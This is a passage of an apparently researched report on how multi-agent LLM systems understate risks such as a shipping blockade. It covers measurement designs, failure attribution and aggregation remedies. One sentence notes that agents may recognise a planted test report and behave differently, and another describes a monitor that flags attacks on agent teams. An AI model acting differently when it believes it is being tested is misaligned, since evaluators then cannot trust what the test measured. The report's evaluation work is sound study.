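The system includes an agent that builds a portfolio as different as possible from the others while keeping an acceptable balance of risk and return. Eighteen of the other agents ranked this portfolio last, and it received 2.7% of the final weight. The agent makes the proposals more varied, but it doesn't look for overlooked evidence. Its portfolio would differ from the rest whether or not a blockade was likely.

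Ang and colleagues warn that if all the agents use the same LLM, correlated errors could turn 21 apparently different methods into "a single hidden bet". They suggest using models from several developers and keeping some calculations outside the LLMs.

#### The run does not show a bias toward calm

In the one reported run, the agents leaned toward caution, if anything. They set six of the seven return estimates listed in the paper lower than an automatic blend of the methods did, and set none higher. Ang and colleagues attribute this mainly to high share prices, but acknowledge that the agents might be pessimistic. A single run can't show which explanation is right. The system could also be too cautious about expensive shares and still overlook a political risk such as a blockade.

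They suggest that a future version could replace the macro agent with a team of specialists, including one for geopolitical risk, under an agent acting as chief economist. A specialist would be more likely to notice a naval exercise near a strait. But the chief economist would combine the specialists' views much as the existing reviews and votes do, so several specialists with no evidence about the strait could still outweigh one specialist's warning.

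## How can the bias be measured and traced to its source?

A developer can measure how much bias a multi-agent system adds by running the same cases under four conditions:

- **Alone:** each agent answers from its own evidence, and nobody combines the answers.
- **Independent (P):** the agents answer separately, and the system's usual rule combines their answers.
- **Interacting (I):** the system runs as it would in real use.
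- **Full information (F):** one agent gets all the evidence and answers by itself.

The gap between the interacting system and the full-information answer then splits into two parts:

I − F = (I − P) + (P − F)

The first part, I − P, is the interaction effect. The second part, P − F, comes from dividing the evidence between agents and from the combining rule, because the agents in condition P never communicate.

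Suppose the manufacturer tests its five agents on past cases that each included a warning sign about a strait. The logistics, finance and politics agents mostly learn of the same warning from different sources, and the system averages the five answers.

| Condition | Average forecast of a blockade |
|---|---|
| Demand and cost agents alone | 10% each |
| Logistics, finance and politics agents alone | 24%, 27% and 29% |
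| Independent answers, averaged (P) | 20% |
| Interacting system (I) | 12% |
| One agent with all the evidence (F) | 30% |

The system's forecast is 18 points below the full-information answer. Interaction accounts for 8 of those points (12 − 20), and the other 10 (20 − 30) come from the divided evidence and the averaging. If the developer only stopped the agents from talking to each other, more than half of the gap would remain.

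The measured bias depends on which cases are included. The errors that averaging causes in dangerous and quiet years can cancel, so P − F may be close to zero over all years. The developer should therefore also examine the dangerous cases separately, selecting them by the evidence available beforehand rather than by what happened later. If the test set included only cases that ended in a blockade, even an ideal forecaster would appear to underestimate the risk, because it would rarely have given a probability of 100%.

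Some systems have no obvious condition P. If an orchestrator combines the answers, the developer can give it the five separate answers once and allow no follow-up questions. In a chain, the agents may have different jobs and never state a forecast, so the developer has to ask each agent for one. Asking may draw the agent's attention to a risk that the normal system would overlook.

### Checking the reference against outcomes

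F shows what one agent makes of the evidence, which may not be what the evidence supports. The agent may overlook a fact in a long prompt, or its model may underestimate every blockade. If Y is the share of test cases in which a blockade followed, the system's full error is:

I − Y = (I − P) + (P − F) + (F − Y)

The same three forecasts can mean very different things, depending on Y.

| Blockades in the test cases (Y) | Error of F (30%) | Error of P (20%) | Error of I (12%) |
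|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −15 points | −25 points | −33 points |
| 30% | 0 | −10 points | −18 points |
| 10% | +20 points | +10 points | +2 points |

In the last row, the full-information agent greatly overestimates the risk, and the discussion brings the forecast almost to the right level. Someone who treated F as the truth would report a bias of −18 points and might try to correct the post-discussion forecast, even though it is the most accurate of the three.

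### How many outcomes does it take?

Checking forecasts against outcomes takes a long time when the event is rare. Suppose a system always says 5% and the true rate is 10%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. A standard approximation for the number of cases is:

n = [1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90)]² / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 185

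The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve for the chosen false-alarm rate and power. In 185 cases, the system's forecasts imply about 9 blockades, while the true rate would produce 18 or 19. A count of 16 or more would be convincing evidence that the forecasts are too low. An exact calculation gives a requirement closer to 200 cases. Detecting a smaller bias takes far more, such as about 1,540 cases to tell a true rate of 10% from a stated 8%.

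These cases must have known outcomes and be independent of one another. Forecasts about five ports, for example, may all depend on whether the same war breaks out. If cases come in groups of five and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the required number of cases grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, from 185 to about 400.

Running the system repeatedly on one case is no substitute for testing it on more cases. A thousand runs would show precisely what the system forecasts for one strait in one year, but there would still be only one outcome to compare those forecasts with.

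Using more cases also makes the estimate more precise when the developer measures only the interaction effect, which doesn't require outcomes. Suppose this effect has a standard deviation of 15 points between cases and 10 points between repeated measurements of the same case. With ten cases and 100 measurements of each, the average effect has a standard error of 4.8 points. With 100 cases and ten measurements of each, the standard error is 1.5 points, although both designs require 1,000 measurements.

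Detecting the 8-point interaction effect in the example would take only about 30 cases with ten measurements each. A developer can therefore learn that discussion lowers the forecasts long before enough outcomes are available to tell whether the lower forecasts are wrong.

### Planting evidence of known strength

In a planted-evidence test, the developer gives one agent an invented report and measures how much the system's forecast changes. Suppose that, according to the background material, such reports appear in 40% of years with a blockade and 10% of years without one. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a 10% forecast of a blockade should rise to 31%.

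If the system reports 13% instead, its log-odds have risen from −2.20 to −1.90. This is an increase of 0.30, while the report should have added ln 4, or 1.39. About 21% of the evidence's weight reached the output:

share of weight = (log-odds with the report − log-odds without it) / ln(likelihood ratio)

The developer has to measure the forecast without the warning rather than assume it equals the base rate. A good control is to give the same agent a neutral report of the same length. If the system forecasts 8% with the neutral report and 13% with the warning, 39% of the warning's weight reached the forecast.

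Giving the warning to a single agent shows how much of the loss occurs before any interaction. If that agent raises its forecast only from 10% to 20%, it uses 58% of the report's weight. A system whose forecast rises from 10% to 13% then passes on a little over a third of the weight the agent used.

A reassuring report as strong as the warning can show whether the system loses more of one kind of evidence than the other. If the report has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, it should lower the forecast from 10% to 2.7%. If the system's forecast falls only to 4%, the system has kept 71% of the reassurance, compared with 21% of the warning. Its forecasts would then be too low even if it received equal amounts of alarming and reassuring evidence.

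The developer can test whether political evidence has less effect than cost evidence by planting two reports, one about a naval exercise and one about insurance costs, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, and giving each report to two different agents. The table shows an invented result, starting from a probability of 10%.

| Planted report | Politics agent receives it | Cost agent receives it |
|---|---|---|
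| Naval exercise | 13% (21% of the weight) | 20% (58%) |
| Insurance costs | 14% (28%) | 21% (63%) |

Here, the agent that receives the report matters much more than the topic. If the developer had tested only the naval report with the politics agent and the insurance report with the cost agent, the system would have seemed to discount political evidence. Repeating the test with a different speaking order would show whether the politics agent has little influence because it speaks last.

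*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) lists four ways to test whether something in an agent's history caused its behavior: planting information, using neutral controls, repairing past errors, and keeping a message unchanged while naming a different source for it. The paper cites *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which presented the same wrong claim either as the model's own thought or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Changing the claim's stated source raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. The manufacturer could use the same method to test whether a warning is given less weight when it comes from the politics agent than from a database.

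A planted report can conflict with what the agents find elsewhere. If a news search shows no naval exercise, the agents are right to doubt the report, and a small change in the forecast doesn't indicate a bias. The developer should therefore also control what the searches return during the test. The agents may also recognize an unrealistic report as part of a test and treat it differently.

### Changing one part of the system

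Once the developer knows that interaction lowers the forecast, the next step is to find out which part of the system is responsible. Several changes are easy to try:

- **Remove a link.** If the politics agent's forecast stays higher when it can't see the demand agent's answer, that answer was lowering it.
- **Change the speaking order.** If the result follows whichever agent speaks first, the agents are probably copying early answers.
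- **Change the group size.** If adding agents without evidence moves the result toward the base rate, they are diluting the informed forecasts.
- **Swap the combining rule.** The developer can apply a new rule to saved answers without running the agents again.

Testing these changes only one at a time can be misleading. In the four-condition example, suppose discussion lowers the three informed agents' forecasts to 13%, 13% and 14%, while the other two stay at 10%. The developer then tries a rule that excludes agents without evidence.

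| | Average of all five agents | Average of the three informed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents discuss | 12% | 13% |
| Agents answer separately | 20% | 27% |

The new rule adds 7 points when the agents answer separately but only 1 point when they discuss, because the informed agents have already lowered their forecasts during the discussion. A developer who tested the rule only on the existing system, where the agents discuss, would probably discard it.

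The Shapley value, a method from game theory, splits the total improvement among the changes by averaging each change's effect over every order in which the changes could be made. The new rule adds 1 point if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so its share is 4 points. Stopping the discussion adds 8 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its share is 11. The two shares add up to the full 15-point rise from 12% to 27%.

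Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, compared this method with the simpler one of changing one agent alone. They mainly used teams of GPT-5.4 agents on four benchmarks covering planning, office work, web research and programming. The two methods ranked the agents fairly similarly, with average correlations between 0.66 and 0.82, and the simpler method used between about a half and a twelfth of the tokens. But the correlations fell to between 0.10 and 0.50 on the office tasks, where two agents had the same role. Removing either one made little difference because the other could do its work. The simpler method could likewise miss two agents that both reassure the rest of the team.

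The result also depends on whether the developer removes an agent or replaces it. When Lu and colleagues removed agents, the orchestrator often seemed to matter most, because the system couldn't work without it. The effects were spread more evenly when they replaced an agent's model but kept its role. Replacing an agent with one known to be neutral is usually a better way to find a source of bias than removing it, because removal also takes away the agent's evidence and role.

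Lu and colleagues found that LLMs are unreliable at guessing what would have happened without a certain agent, though asking them takes less computation than rerunning the system. On the planning benchmark, the guesses disagreed with real runs in 30 to 52% of cases, mostly by predicting success where the system failed. GPT-5.4 guessed no better than the smaller GPT-5 mini.

### Replaying a run

With logs, a developer can return to a moment in a past run, change one message, and let the agents continue from there. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, points out that an agent's influence often travels through other agents' responses, so the later agents have to run again. If the developer removes a reassuring message from the log but keeps the replies to it, most of the reassurance may remain.

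A replay is useful only if it matches the original run when nothing has been changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no LLM could add variation. Copies restored from the same saved state with the same random seed always agreed. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't record how far the run had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. Saving that position removed the differences.

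Comparing copies only with one another would have missed this problem, and so would comparing only final scores, which were the same in every condition. LLMs make exact replay harder because a model on a company's servers can give different answers to identical requests, so the developer has to run the original and changed versions many times and compare their average forecasts. A batch of unchanged replays should first match the original system's average.

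Correcting a message in a replay is also a problem if the original message has already had consequences. Suppose an agent called the route safe and the orchestrator then signed a contract. A replay that corrects the message but keeps the contract creates a situation that could never have arisen. It measures how the agents respond to the corrected message after signing, but not what would have happened if the message had been correct from the start. The replay has to begin before the message was sent to measure that.

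### Finding the step where a run failed

Most research on tracing errors is about identifying which agent and which step made a run fail. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would have made the run succeed. A run can contain several such errors, and benchmarks usually count only the earliest.

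*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a widely used benchmark for finding the agent and step responsible for a failure. The first methods found the right step in only 25.5% and 8.8% of cases on its two parts. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer benchmark of 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with logs that include everything each agent read. An LLM agent that could search the full logs and knew the correct final answer found the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the decisive step in 30.3%, or 33.3% when it could also rerun the system. With logs that showed only the agents' outputs, the figures fell to 54% for the agent and 17% for the step. Developers should therefore save what each agent received as well as what it wrote.

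The correct labels are partly a matter of judgment. When Chen and colleagues' experts labeled the runs independently, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If one agent makes a mistake that a later agent is supposed to catch, the benchmark labels the later agent as responsible. A developer who wants to know where a bias begins may prefer to label the first one.

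High scores on other benchmarks can be misleading too. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always selects the last step as the cause of failure, regardless of what happened in the run. It was right 67 to 96% of the time. They also examined 596 failures in simulated customer service and found that a single action made success impossible in only 66 of them (11.1%). In the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and the label marked the point where it gave up, usually near the end. The rule did little better than chance on the failures with a verified decisive step. They therefore recommend reporting how much a method improves on this kind of rule.

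Bias often has no decisive step either. If the politics agent lowers its forecast by a few points, a summary leaves out one sign, and an average dilutes the rest, no single correction would restore the right forecast. A forecast of 12% doesn't count as a failed run, because 12% may be right for some cases. Methods that compare average results are a better fit:

- *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) generates one step many times, lets the run continue each time, and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, its validation covers only two artificial models with known causes.
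- C3, a method covered in the review *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), keeps the conversation so far fixed and samples different messages from one agent. The manufacturer could use it to test how the politics agent's wording affects the final forecast.
- *EDGE* (2026) tests whether one error causes another. It corrects the first, reruns the later steps with the same tool results, and checks whether the second disappears. An LLM judges whether each error is present, so mistakes by that judge can distort the result.

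### Estimating how errors spread

Rerunning a system is expensive, so some methods estimate from ordinary logs how errors pass between agents. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, predict whether an agent's answer is wrong by adding effects on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of an error = b + (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

Here b reflects the agent's own uncertainty, and r is the estimated probability that the previous agent was wrong. The effect of the exchange is δ₀ if the previous agent was right and δ₁ if it was wrong. If δ₁ is positive, the agent tends to adopt the previous agent's error, and if δ₁ is negative, the agent tends to correct it.

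Suppose b is −1, δ₀ is −0.5 and δ₁ is 1.5. On its own, b implies a 27% risk of error. The risk falls to 18% if the earlier agent was certainly right and rises to 62% if it was certainly wrong. If r is 30%, the formula gives a risk of 29%. In a chain, the calculation for the next agent uses this 29% as r.

Ganguly and colleagues tested the method on teams of four small Qwen3 agents answering mathematics, medical and general questions. They measured how often it gave a wrong final answer a higher risk than a right one, where guessing would score 0.5. On average, it scored about 0.05 higher than an earlier method. In chains, using the estimates from all earlier steps instead of only the previous agent's own uncertainty raised the average score from 0.631 to 0.655. The improvements are modest, and Ganguly and colleagues stress that the estimated effects are associations, not causes. The method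 predicts only whether an answer is wrong, so a developer tracing a bias would need separate estimates for answers that are too high and too low.

Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, measure what discussion does by saving each agent's first, intermediate and final answers. They gave groups of three LLM agents a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, and compared them with people who had solved similar puzzles in 500 group chats. Their main measures are:

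- **Gain:** the group's average final score minus its average first score.
- **Best-member gap:** the average final score minus the best member's first score.
- **Recovery:** the share of wrong first answers that end up right.
- **Drift:** the share of right first answers that end up wrong.

A group's average score can rise while many members switch from correct answers to wrong ones and many others do the reverse. Groups of Qwen3-14B agents raised their average score from 0.73 to 0.85, and human groups gained the same amount, from 0.59 to 0.71. But 62% of the Qwen agents that began with a fully correct answer ended with a wrong one, compared with 20% of people. The agents were also more likely to recover from a wrong answer (55% against 27%).

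A developer can adapt recovery and drift to look for bias. In the strait example, the developer could count how often agents abandon a forecast that was too low and how often they abandon one that was too high. If they abandon high forecasts much more often than equally wrong low ones, discussion pushes the team toward lower forecasts. One drawback of saving first answers is that an agent may defend an answer more firmly once it has written it down.

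### Tracing and predicting rare disasters

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei et al., 2026) uses Shapley values to trace extreme events in simulated economies, markets and social networks back to agents' actions. The method replaces some of those actions with safe ones, reruns the simulation, and measures how much the risk changes. In the economies, most of the risk had usually built up long before the event, while in the social networks it appeared just before.

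Exact Shapley values would require too many reruns, so Tang and colleagues estimate them from samples. In small simulations with 20 actions, 1,000 samples gave estimates very close to the exact values. These results support the sampling method, but they don't test the experts' choices of what counts as a safe action or an extreme event. For example, if the safe action for a forecasting agent were to repeat the base rate, the method would count every justified warning as a source of risk.

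Other methods try to detect problems while the agents are still working. *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-Evolution* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns how message content and communication patterns normally change together, then flags departures. In simulated teams of 12 to 15 agents, it gave a warning about 10 rounds before the first openly harmful message during attacks, and about 3 rounds ahead in failures without an attack. A simpler version that used only communication patterns raised false alarms in 32% of busy but healthy conversations, compared with 7% for the full method.

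A detector of unusual behavior can easily miss a constant bias. If a team understates the risk of a blockade in every run, the detector learns to treat understatement as normal. Naagarajan and Streif's detector, which compares a model's internal activity with that in successful runs, could have the same weakness if those runs were biased.

### Choosing a reference when there is no true answer

Some questions have no outcome to check an answer against, such as whether the manufacturer should drop a supplier that pays very low wages. Tak and colleagues studied only puzzles with correct answers, and they note that other tasks need their own definitions of quality and loss.

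The interaction effect can still be measured. Suppose the agents' independent answers, combined by the usual rule, favor dropping the supplier in 50% of such cases, and the interacting system does so in 30%. Discussion has lowered the rate by 20 percentage points. But if a panel of the company's employees would drop the supplier in 25% of the cases, discussion has also brought the system closer to the panel's view. Neither reference is neutral, because the independent answers reflect the models' training and the panel's answers reflect who sits on it.

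A consistency test requires less agreement about values. The developer changes a detail that should not matter, such as the supplier's country when wages and living costs stay the same, and checks whether the recommendation changes. The test can reveal unequal treatment, but a system that is too lenient toward every supplier would pass.

A written standard can serve as the reference if people accept its rules. But the size of a measured bias can depend on who applies the standard. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy tasks, the LLM judge and the human raters both scored teams as less ethical than single agents, but the gap was larger in the LLM's scores.

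The standard can also change which agent appears to be responsible. Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind each agent in a medical team, one at a time. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the team's medical ethics score by 0.06, more than any other replacement did. Ranking the agents by their contribution to ethics almost reversed their ranking by accuracy. A developer therefore has to choose the standard before looking for the agent that causes the bias.

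## What reduces the bias, and what makes it worse?

A remedy helps only if it matches the cause of the bias. For example, stopping agents from talking prevents copying, but it also keeps each agent's evidence from reaching the others. Developers should therefore find the cause before choosing a remedy, for instance with the four-condition comparison.

| Cause | Remedy | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
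| Agents leave their evidence unmentioned | Collect everyone's facts before anyone recommends an answer | A long list can bury the important facts |
| Agents copy one another | Sealed first estimates, anonymous feedback, fewer links | Evidence stays with the agent that holds it |
| Averaging dilutes separate evidence | Add up the evidence, or extremize from the base rate | Shared evidence counts several times |
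| Nobody considers the risks together | Make one agent responsible for joint scenarios | That agent's mistakes affect the whole result |
| Agents share the same error | Mix different models | Different models still share many errors |

### One agent with all the evidence

The simplest remedy is to replace the team with a single agent that has all the evidence. In the strait example, this agent would forecast 75%, and no warning sign could be lost through discussion, a summary or a combining rule. On HiddenBench, single agents with all the facts did far better than groups that had to pool them.

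A single run can still go wrong by chance, but averaging several runs reduces this error. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from a research lab at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents research the same question separately, and each gives a probability. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, the average squared error was about 0.118 for a single forecast and 0.114 for the average of ten. A median or trimmed mean did about equally well. On a larger set of questions, most of the improvement came from the first five forecasts. The manufacturer could likewise run one fully informed agent five or ten times and average the results.

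A single agent isn't always possible or best. Confidentiality rules may bar the agent that reads the carriers' data from seeing the insurer's, or the evidence may be too long for one agent to use well. Specialists can also do better work, as they did on the financial-analysis benchmark. One agent can't correct a bias in its own model, such as a base rate that is too low. But a single agent is easy to test, so a developer can use it as the baseline a team has to beat.

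### Disclosure before discussion

If the evidence has to stay divided, each agent can list its relevant facts before any agent recommends an answer. The two-stage protocol tested on HiddenBench begins this way, and it greatly improved accuracy. The request for facts should name the decision, because an agent may not know which of its facts matter. For example, asking the politics agent to "list anything that could affect whether ships can pass the strait this year" would prompt it to mention the naval exercise, while "summarize your findings" might not.

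*Consilience* describes a more elaborate method, in which a program decides after every message what the group needs next:

1. Each agent reports a probability for every possible answer.
2. The program measures the group's uncertainty, the disagreement between agents, the length of the discussion, and whether the last message repeated old information or added a relevant fact. It also checks for premature agreement, which means that the group is more than 70% confident early on although the last message added little.
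3. A controller proposes one of four moves. It can challenge the leading answer or ask for an explanation of a disagreement, and the agent that disagrees most with the group responds. Or it can ask for a new fact or for a quiet agent's evidence, and the agent that has spoken least responds.
4. The program tries out all four moves from the same point and scores the resulting discussions on the measures from step 2. If the proposed move scores too far below the best one, the program uses the best one instead.
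5. The chosen message joins the discussion, and the process repeats until the agents vote.

Twelve models averaged 83% accuracy on HiddenBench with fixed rules as the controller, and 26% when agents took turns. With an LLM or a small trained network as the controller, accuracy was 77 to 80%. Accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the request for a quiet agent's evidence. It stayed high when the program picked at random among the moves that passed the check in step 4. So getting quiet agents to speak seems to matter more than finding the best move each time.

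The comparison may not be entirely fair, because the new method seems to have been scored on only 45 of the 65 tasks. Every accuracy reported for it is a multiple of 1/45, while the figures for taking turns fit all 65. Even if the method had failed the other 20 tasks, its accuracy would be 57%, more than twice that of taking turns. But that would be below the 70% that single agents averaged when they had all the facts, so the paper's finding that guided discussion beats full information is much less certain.

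The main drawback is the number of model calls needed to try out every move. With five agents, each turn takes at least 24 calls, compared with one in an ordinary discussion, because each of the four moves requires one message and five updated sets of probabilities.

*Consilience* also provides a statistical guarantee that the proposed move will usually score close to the best available one, if new discussions resemble those used for calibration. This doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The score rewards certainty, which makes sense for puzzles with one right answer but not for forecasts. All else being equal, a group that agrees on a 1% risk of a blockade scores better than one that agrees on 25%, even when 25% is correct.

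### Sealed estimates and Delphi rounds

Sealing first estimates prevents agents from copying whoever answers first. Each agent submits its estimate to a program, which releases all the estimates at once. This takes almost no extra work, but it doesn't pool any evidence, so five sealed estimates in the strait example still average 19%. It is better to share the facts first and then collect sealed estimates. Agents that have seen all three signs can each arrive at 75% without knowing what the others think.

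The Delphi method, which the research organization RAND developed in the 1950s, adds rounds of anonymous feedback. Experts give separate estimates with written reasons. A facilitator summarizes the estimates and reasons without naming anyone, and the experts then revise their estimates. A study with three rounds usually takes three to four months.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces the experts and the facilitator with LLMs. A panel has five agents with different expert roles, such as malware analyst and threat-intelligence analyst. Two rounds with one summary between them take 11 model calls, compared with five for a single round.

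The best evidence of accuracy comes from panels that didn't use the feedback rounds. Five panelists each gave one estimate of how often an AI agent would succeed on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the researchers averaged the estimates. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the averages differed from the real success rates by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. However, the panelists were estimating measured results of AI systems rather than world events, and they saw the results of other agents. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, most of the accuracy disappeared.

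Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds only when comparing LLM panels with human experts. On one set of cybersecurity questions, GPT-5.1's panel differed from a human panel by 5 points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. When estimating how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, the LLM panels gave medians of about 65 mm, compared with 120 mm for the human experts. These comparisons show how closely the panels agree with people, but not whether the feedback made the panels more accurate.

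Feedback can also make agreement look more meaningful than it is. On a set of ransomware questions, panelists with different roles but the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. Panelists with the same role but different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between models.

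A shared misunderstanding can also persist through the rounds. One question was about how much ransomware victims pay when they pay. Four of the five panelists in each panel started from the average over all successful attacks, including those where the victim paid nothing. The researchers found the mistake by reading the panelists' reasoning, and rewording the question largely fixed it.

### Hidden names, hidden counts and fewer links

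Hiding names and vote counts removes two common reasons for agents to copy each other. Imel and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly more often when a list of facts didn't show who had stated each one. The test used a finished list, so the effect could differ in a live debate. Lorenz and Fritz kept all feedback anonymous, so their results don't show how much anonymity contributes.

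Hiding how many agents reported a fact is harmful when their reports are independent evidence. Two reports that ships turned back are worth more than one if each agent saw the ships itself, but not if both read the same shipping bulletin. A good fact list therefore names the original source of each fact, merges reports that share a source, and leaves out which agents repeated it.

Cutting links between agents can also reduce copying. In the stereotype experiments, groups connected in a chain avoided stereotypes more often than groups in which everyone read everyone else. But in a chain, a warning may have to pass through several summaries, and one of them might leave it out. To avoid this, a developer can restrict who sees whose conclusions while giving every agent the same list of facts.

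### Adding up the evidence

Agents should share probabilities and evidence instead of verdicts, because a vote on verdicts can miss every blockade, as in the earlier voting example.

If the agents' evidence is independent, a program can combine their probabilities by adding up how far each one moved from the base rate b:

logit(p′) = logit(b) + Σ [logit(pᵢ) − logit(b)]

Here logit(p) is the log-odds of p. In the strait example, the demand and cost agents stayed at the base rate of 10%, so they add nothing. The other three moved from 10% to 25%, so each adds 1.10 to the log-odds, and the result is 75%. If only the politics agent has evidence and it estimates 60%, the result is 60%, however many uninformed agents the team includes. The rule therefore gives weight to information without anyone deciding in advance which agent will have it.

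The result depends heavily on the base rate. If the manufacturer assumed 5% instead of 10%, the three forecasts of 25% would combine to 93%. If it assumed 20%, they would combine to 37%. The rule also can't recover evidence that matters only in combination, such as the dates of a convoy and a naval exercise, so the agents still need to share the facts themselves.

### Extremizing

Sometimes a developer has only an average forecast and wants to undo the caution that averaging added. Extremizing does this by multiplying its log-odds by a number a greater than 1:

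logit(p′) = a × logit(p)

This formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, toward 0 or 1. With a = 2, a forecast of 80% rises to 94%, and a forecast of 20% falls to 6%. For a rare event, that can be the wrong direction. If blockades happen in 10% of years, a forecast of 20% is already a warning, so undoing the effect of averaging should raise it. The correction then has to start from the base rate:

logit(p′) = logit(b) + a × [logit(p) − logit(b)]

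| Average forecast | a | Extremized from 50% | Extremized from a base rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2 | 6% | 36% |
| 25% | 3 | 4% | 75% |

The last row is the average of the three informed agents in the strait example. Starting from the base rate gives the correct 75%, while the usual formula makes the same average look reassuring even though it is a serious warning.

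#### When pushing away from 50% helps

The usual formula does help with a different problem, LLMs' tendency to hedge toward 50%. Alur and colleagues describe models that say 60% when about 85% would be right. They set a to √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier theoretical work, and the score for the average forecast improved from 0.114 to 0.108. The median forecast of human superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, scored a statistically indistinguishable 0.111 on the same questions. When the researchers fitted the correction to a different set of questions, the score was 0.110, so the best correction doesn't transfer perfectly.

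Hedging and averaging can require opposite corrections. Suppose a team of agents forecasts a 20% risk of a blockade. The right answer may be 8% if the agents are hedging toward 50%, or 36% if the team has averaged separate warnings. The forecast alone doesn't show which problem the team has, so the developer has to check how often blockades followed similar forecasts in the past.

The system also had a supervisor, and its results suggest that an orchestrator can make a group's forecast worse. When an LLM read the ten forecasts and wrote its own final one, it scored 0.117, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor that looked for disagreements, searched for facts to settle them, and changed the average only when it was highly confident did better, scoring 0.1125. Alur and colleagues report a score of 0.108 both for the complete system and for extremizing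 the plain average, so it is unclear how much this supervisor adds once the forecasts have been extremized.

On 1,610 harder forecasts from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, the system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). A weighted average of the two scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the market price lacked.

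#### When extremizing overshoots

Extremizing goes too far when agents share evidence. Satopää and colleagues model how the right amount depends on this overlap. If n agents each have a small and equal amount of information, and λ is the share of it that any two have in common, the typical correction is approximately:

a = n / (1 + (n − 1)λ)

For three agents, a is 3 if they share no evidence, 1.5 if they share half of it, and 1 if they share all of it. The model assumes the event has a 50% chance before anyone sees evidence, and it uses a scale slightly different from log-odds, so these values are only a guide for rare events. In practice, it makes sense to extremize more when forecasters are numerous, expert and diverse, and less when they work together or share sources.

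The table shows what happens in the strait example if the program always extremizes from the base rate with a = 3.

| What the three agents know | Each agent's forecast | Correct answer | Extremized forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate signs | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Two separate signs, one of them known to two agents | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| One sign, known to all three | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| All three signs, after full disclosure | 75% | 75% | 99.95% |

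Copying has the same effect as shared evidence. If one agent finds a warning sign and two others copy its 25% estimate, the program will count one warning as three. Once agents have shared all their facts, they have no separate evidence left to add up. A developer should therefore extremize only sealed estimates from agents with mostly separate sources.

#### Learning the weights from past forecasts

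A program can also learn from past questions how much weight to give each model. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this with ForecastBench forecasts from 70 models, arranged in 16 overlapping groups. They tested whether any pair of weaker models in each group could match the strongest one. They multiplied each forecast by a learned weight and added the results, without requiring the weights to sum to 1.

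In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest model. But the researchers picked the best pairs using the test results, which tends to overstate how well those pairs perform (the optimizer's curse). With learned weights, 28% of all 1,121 pairs matched or beat the strongest model, compared with 6% with a plain average.

These results give little support for extremizing pairs of models by default. In another version, the program learned weights for the log-odds, where a sum above 1 generally means extremizing. By our calculation, the best pair's weights summed to less than 1.1 in 14 of the 16 groups, and to less than 0.95 in seven of those 14. A factor of 1.73 would have been far too strong for most of the groups.

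Learned weights can also make a group underestimate risk. When the program combined probabilities directly, the best pair's weights summed to between 0.66 and 0.81 in nine groups. If both models in such a pair gave 25%, the combined forecast would be 17 to 20%. This reduction may be right for ForecastBench, since Spiro found that models often overstate the chance of "yes". But if a manufacturer used the same weights to forecast blockades, they would lower every forecast, whether or not its agents overstate that risk.

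### Responsibility for joint risks

Better forecasts from each agent won't help if nobody checks how the risks are connected. In the earlier example of three shipping routes, the orchestrator multiplied the routes' risks even though one blockade could close them all. An agent responsible for joint scenarios would first look for a single event that could close several routes. It would start from the risk of a blockade, then add the tiny chance that all three routes fail for separate reasons.

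The same agent, or a person, should compare the final report with the original question and check which agent supplied each estimate and what evidence supported it. In the version of the strait example where the orchestrator rated the political risk as low, this review would show that nobody had estimated the risk of a blockade.

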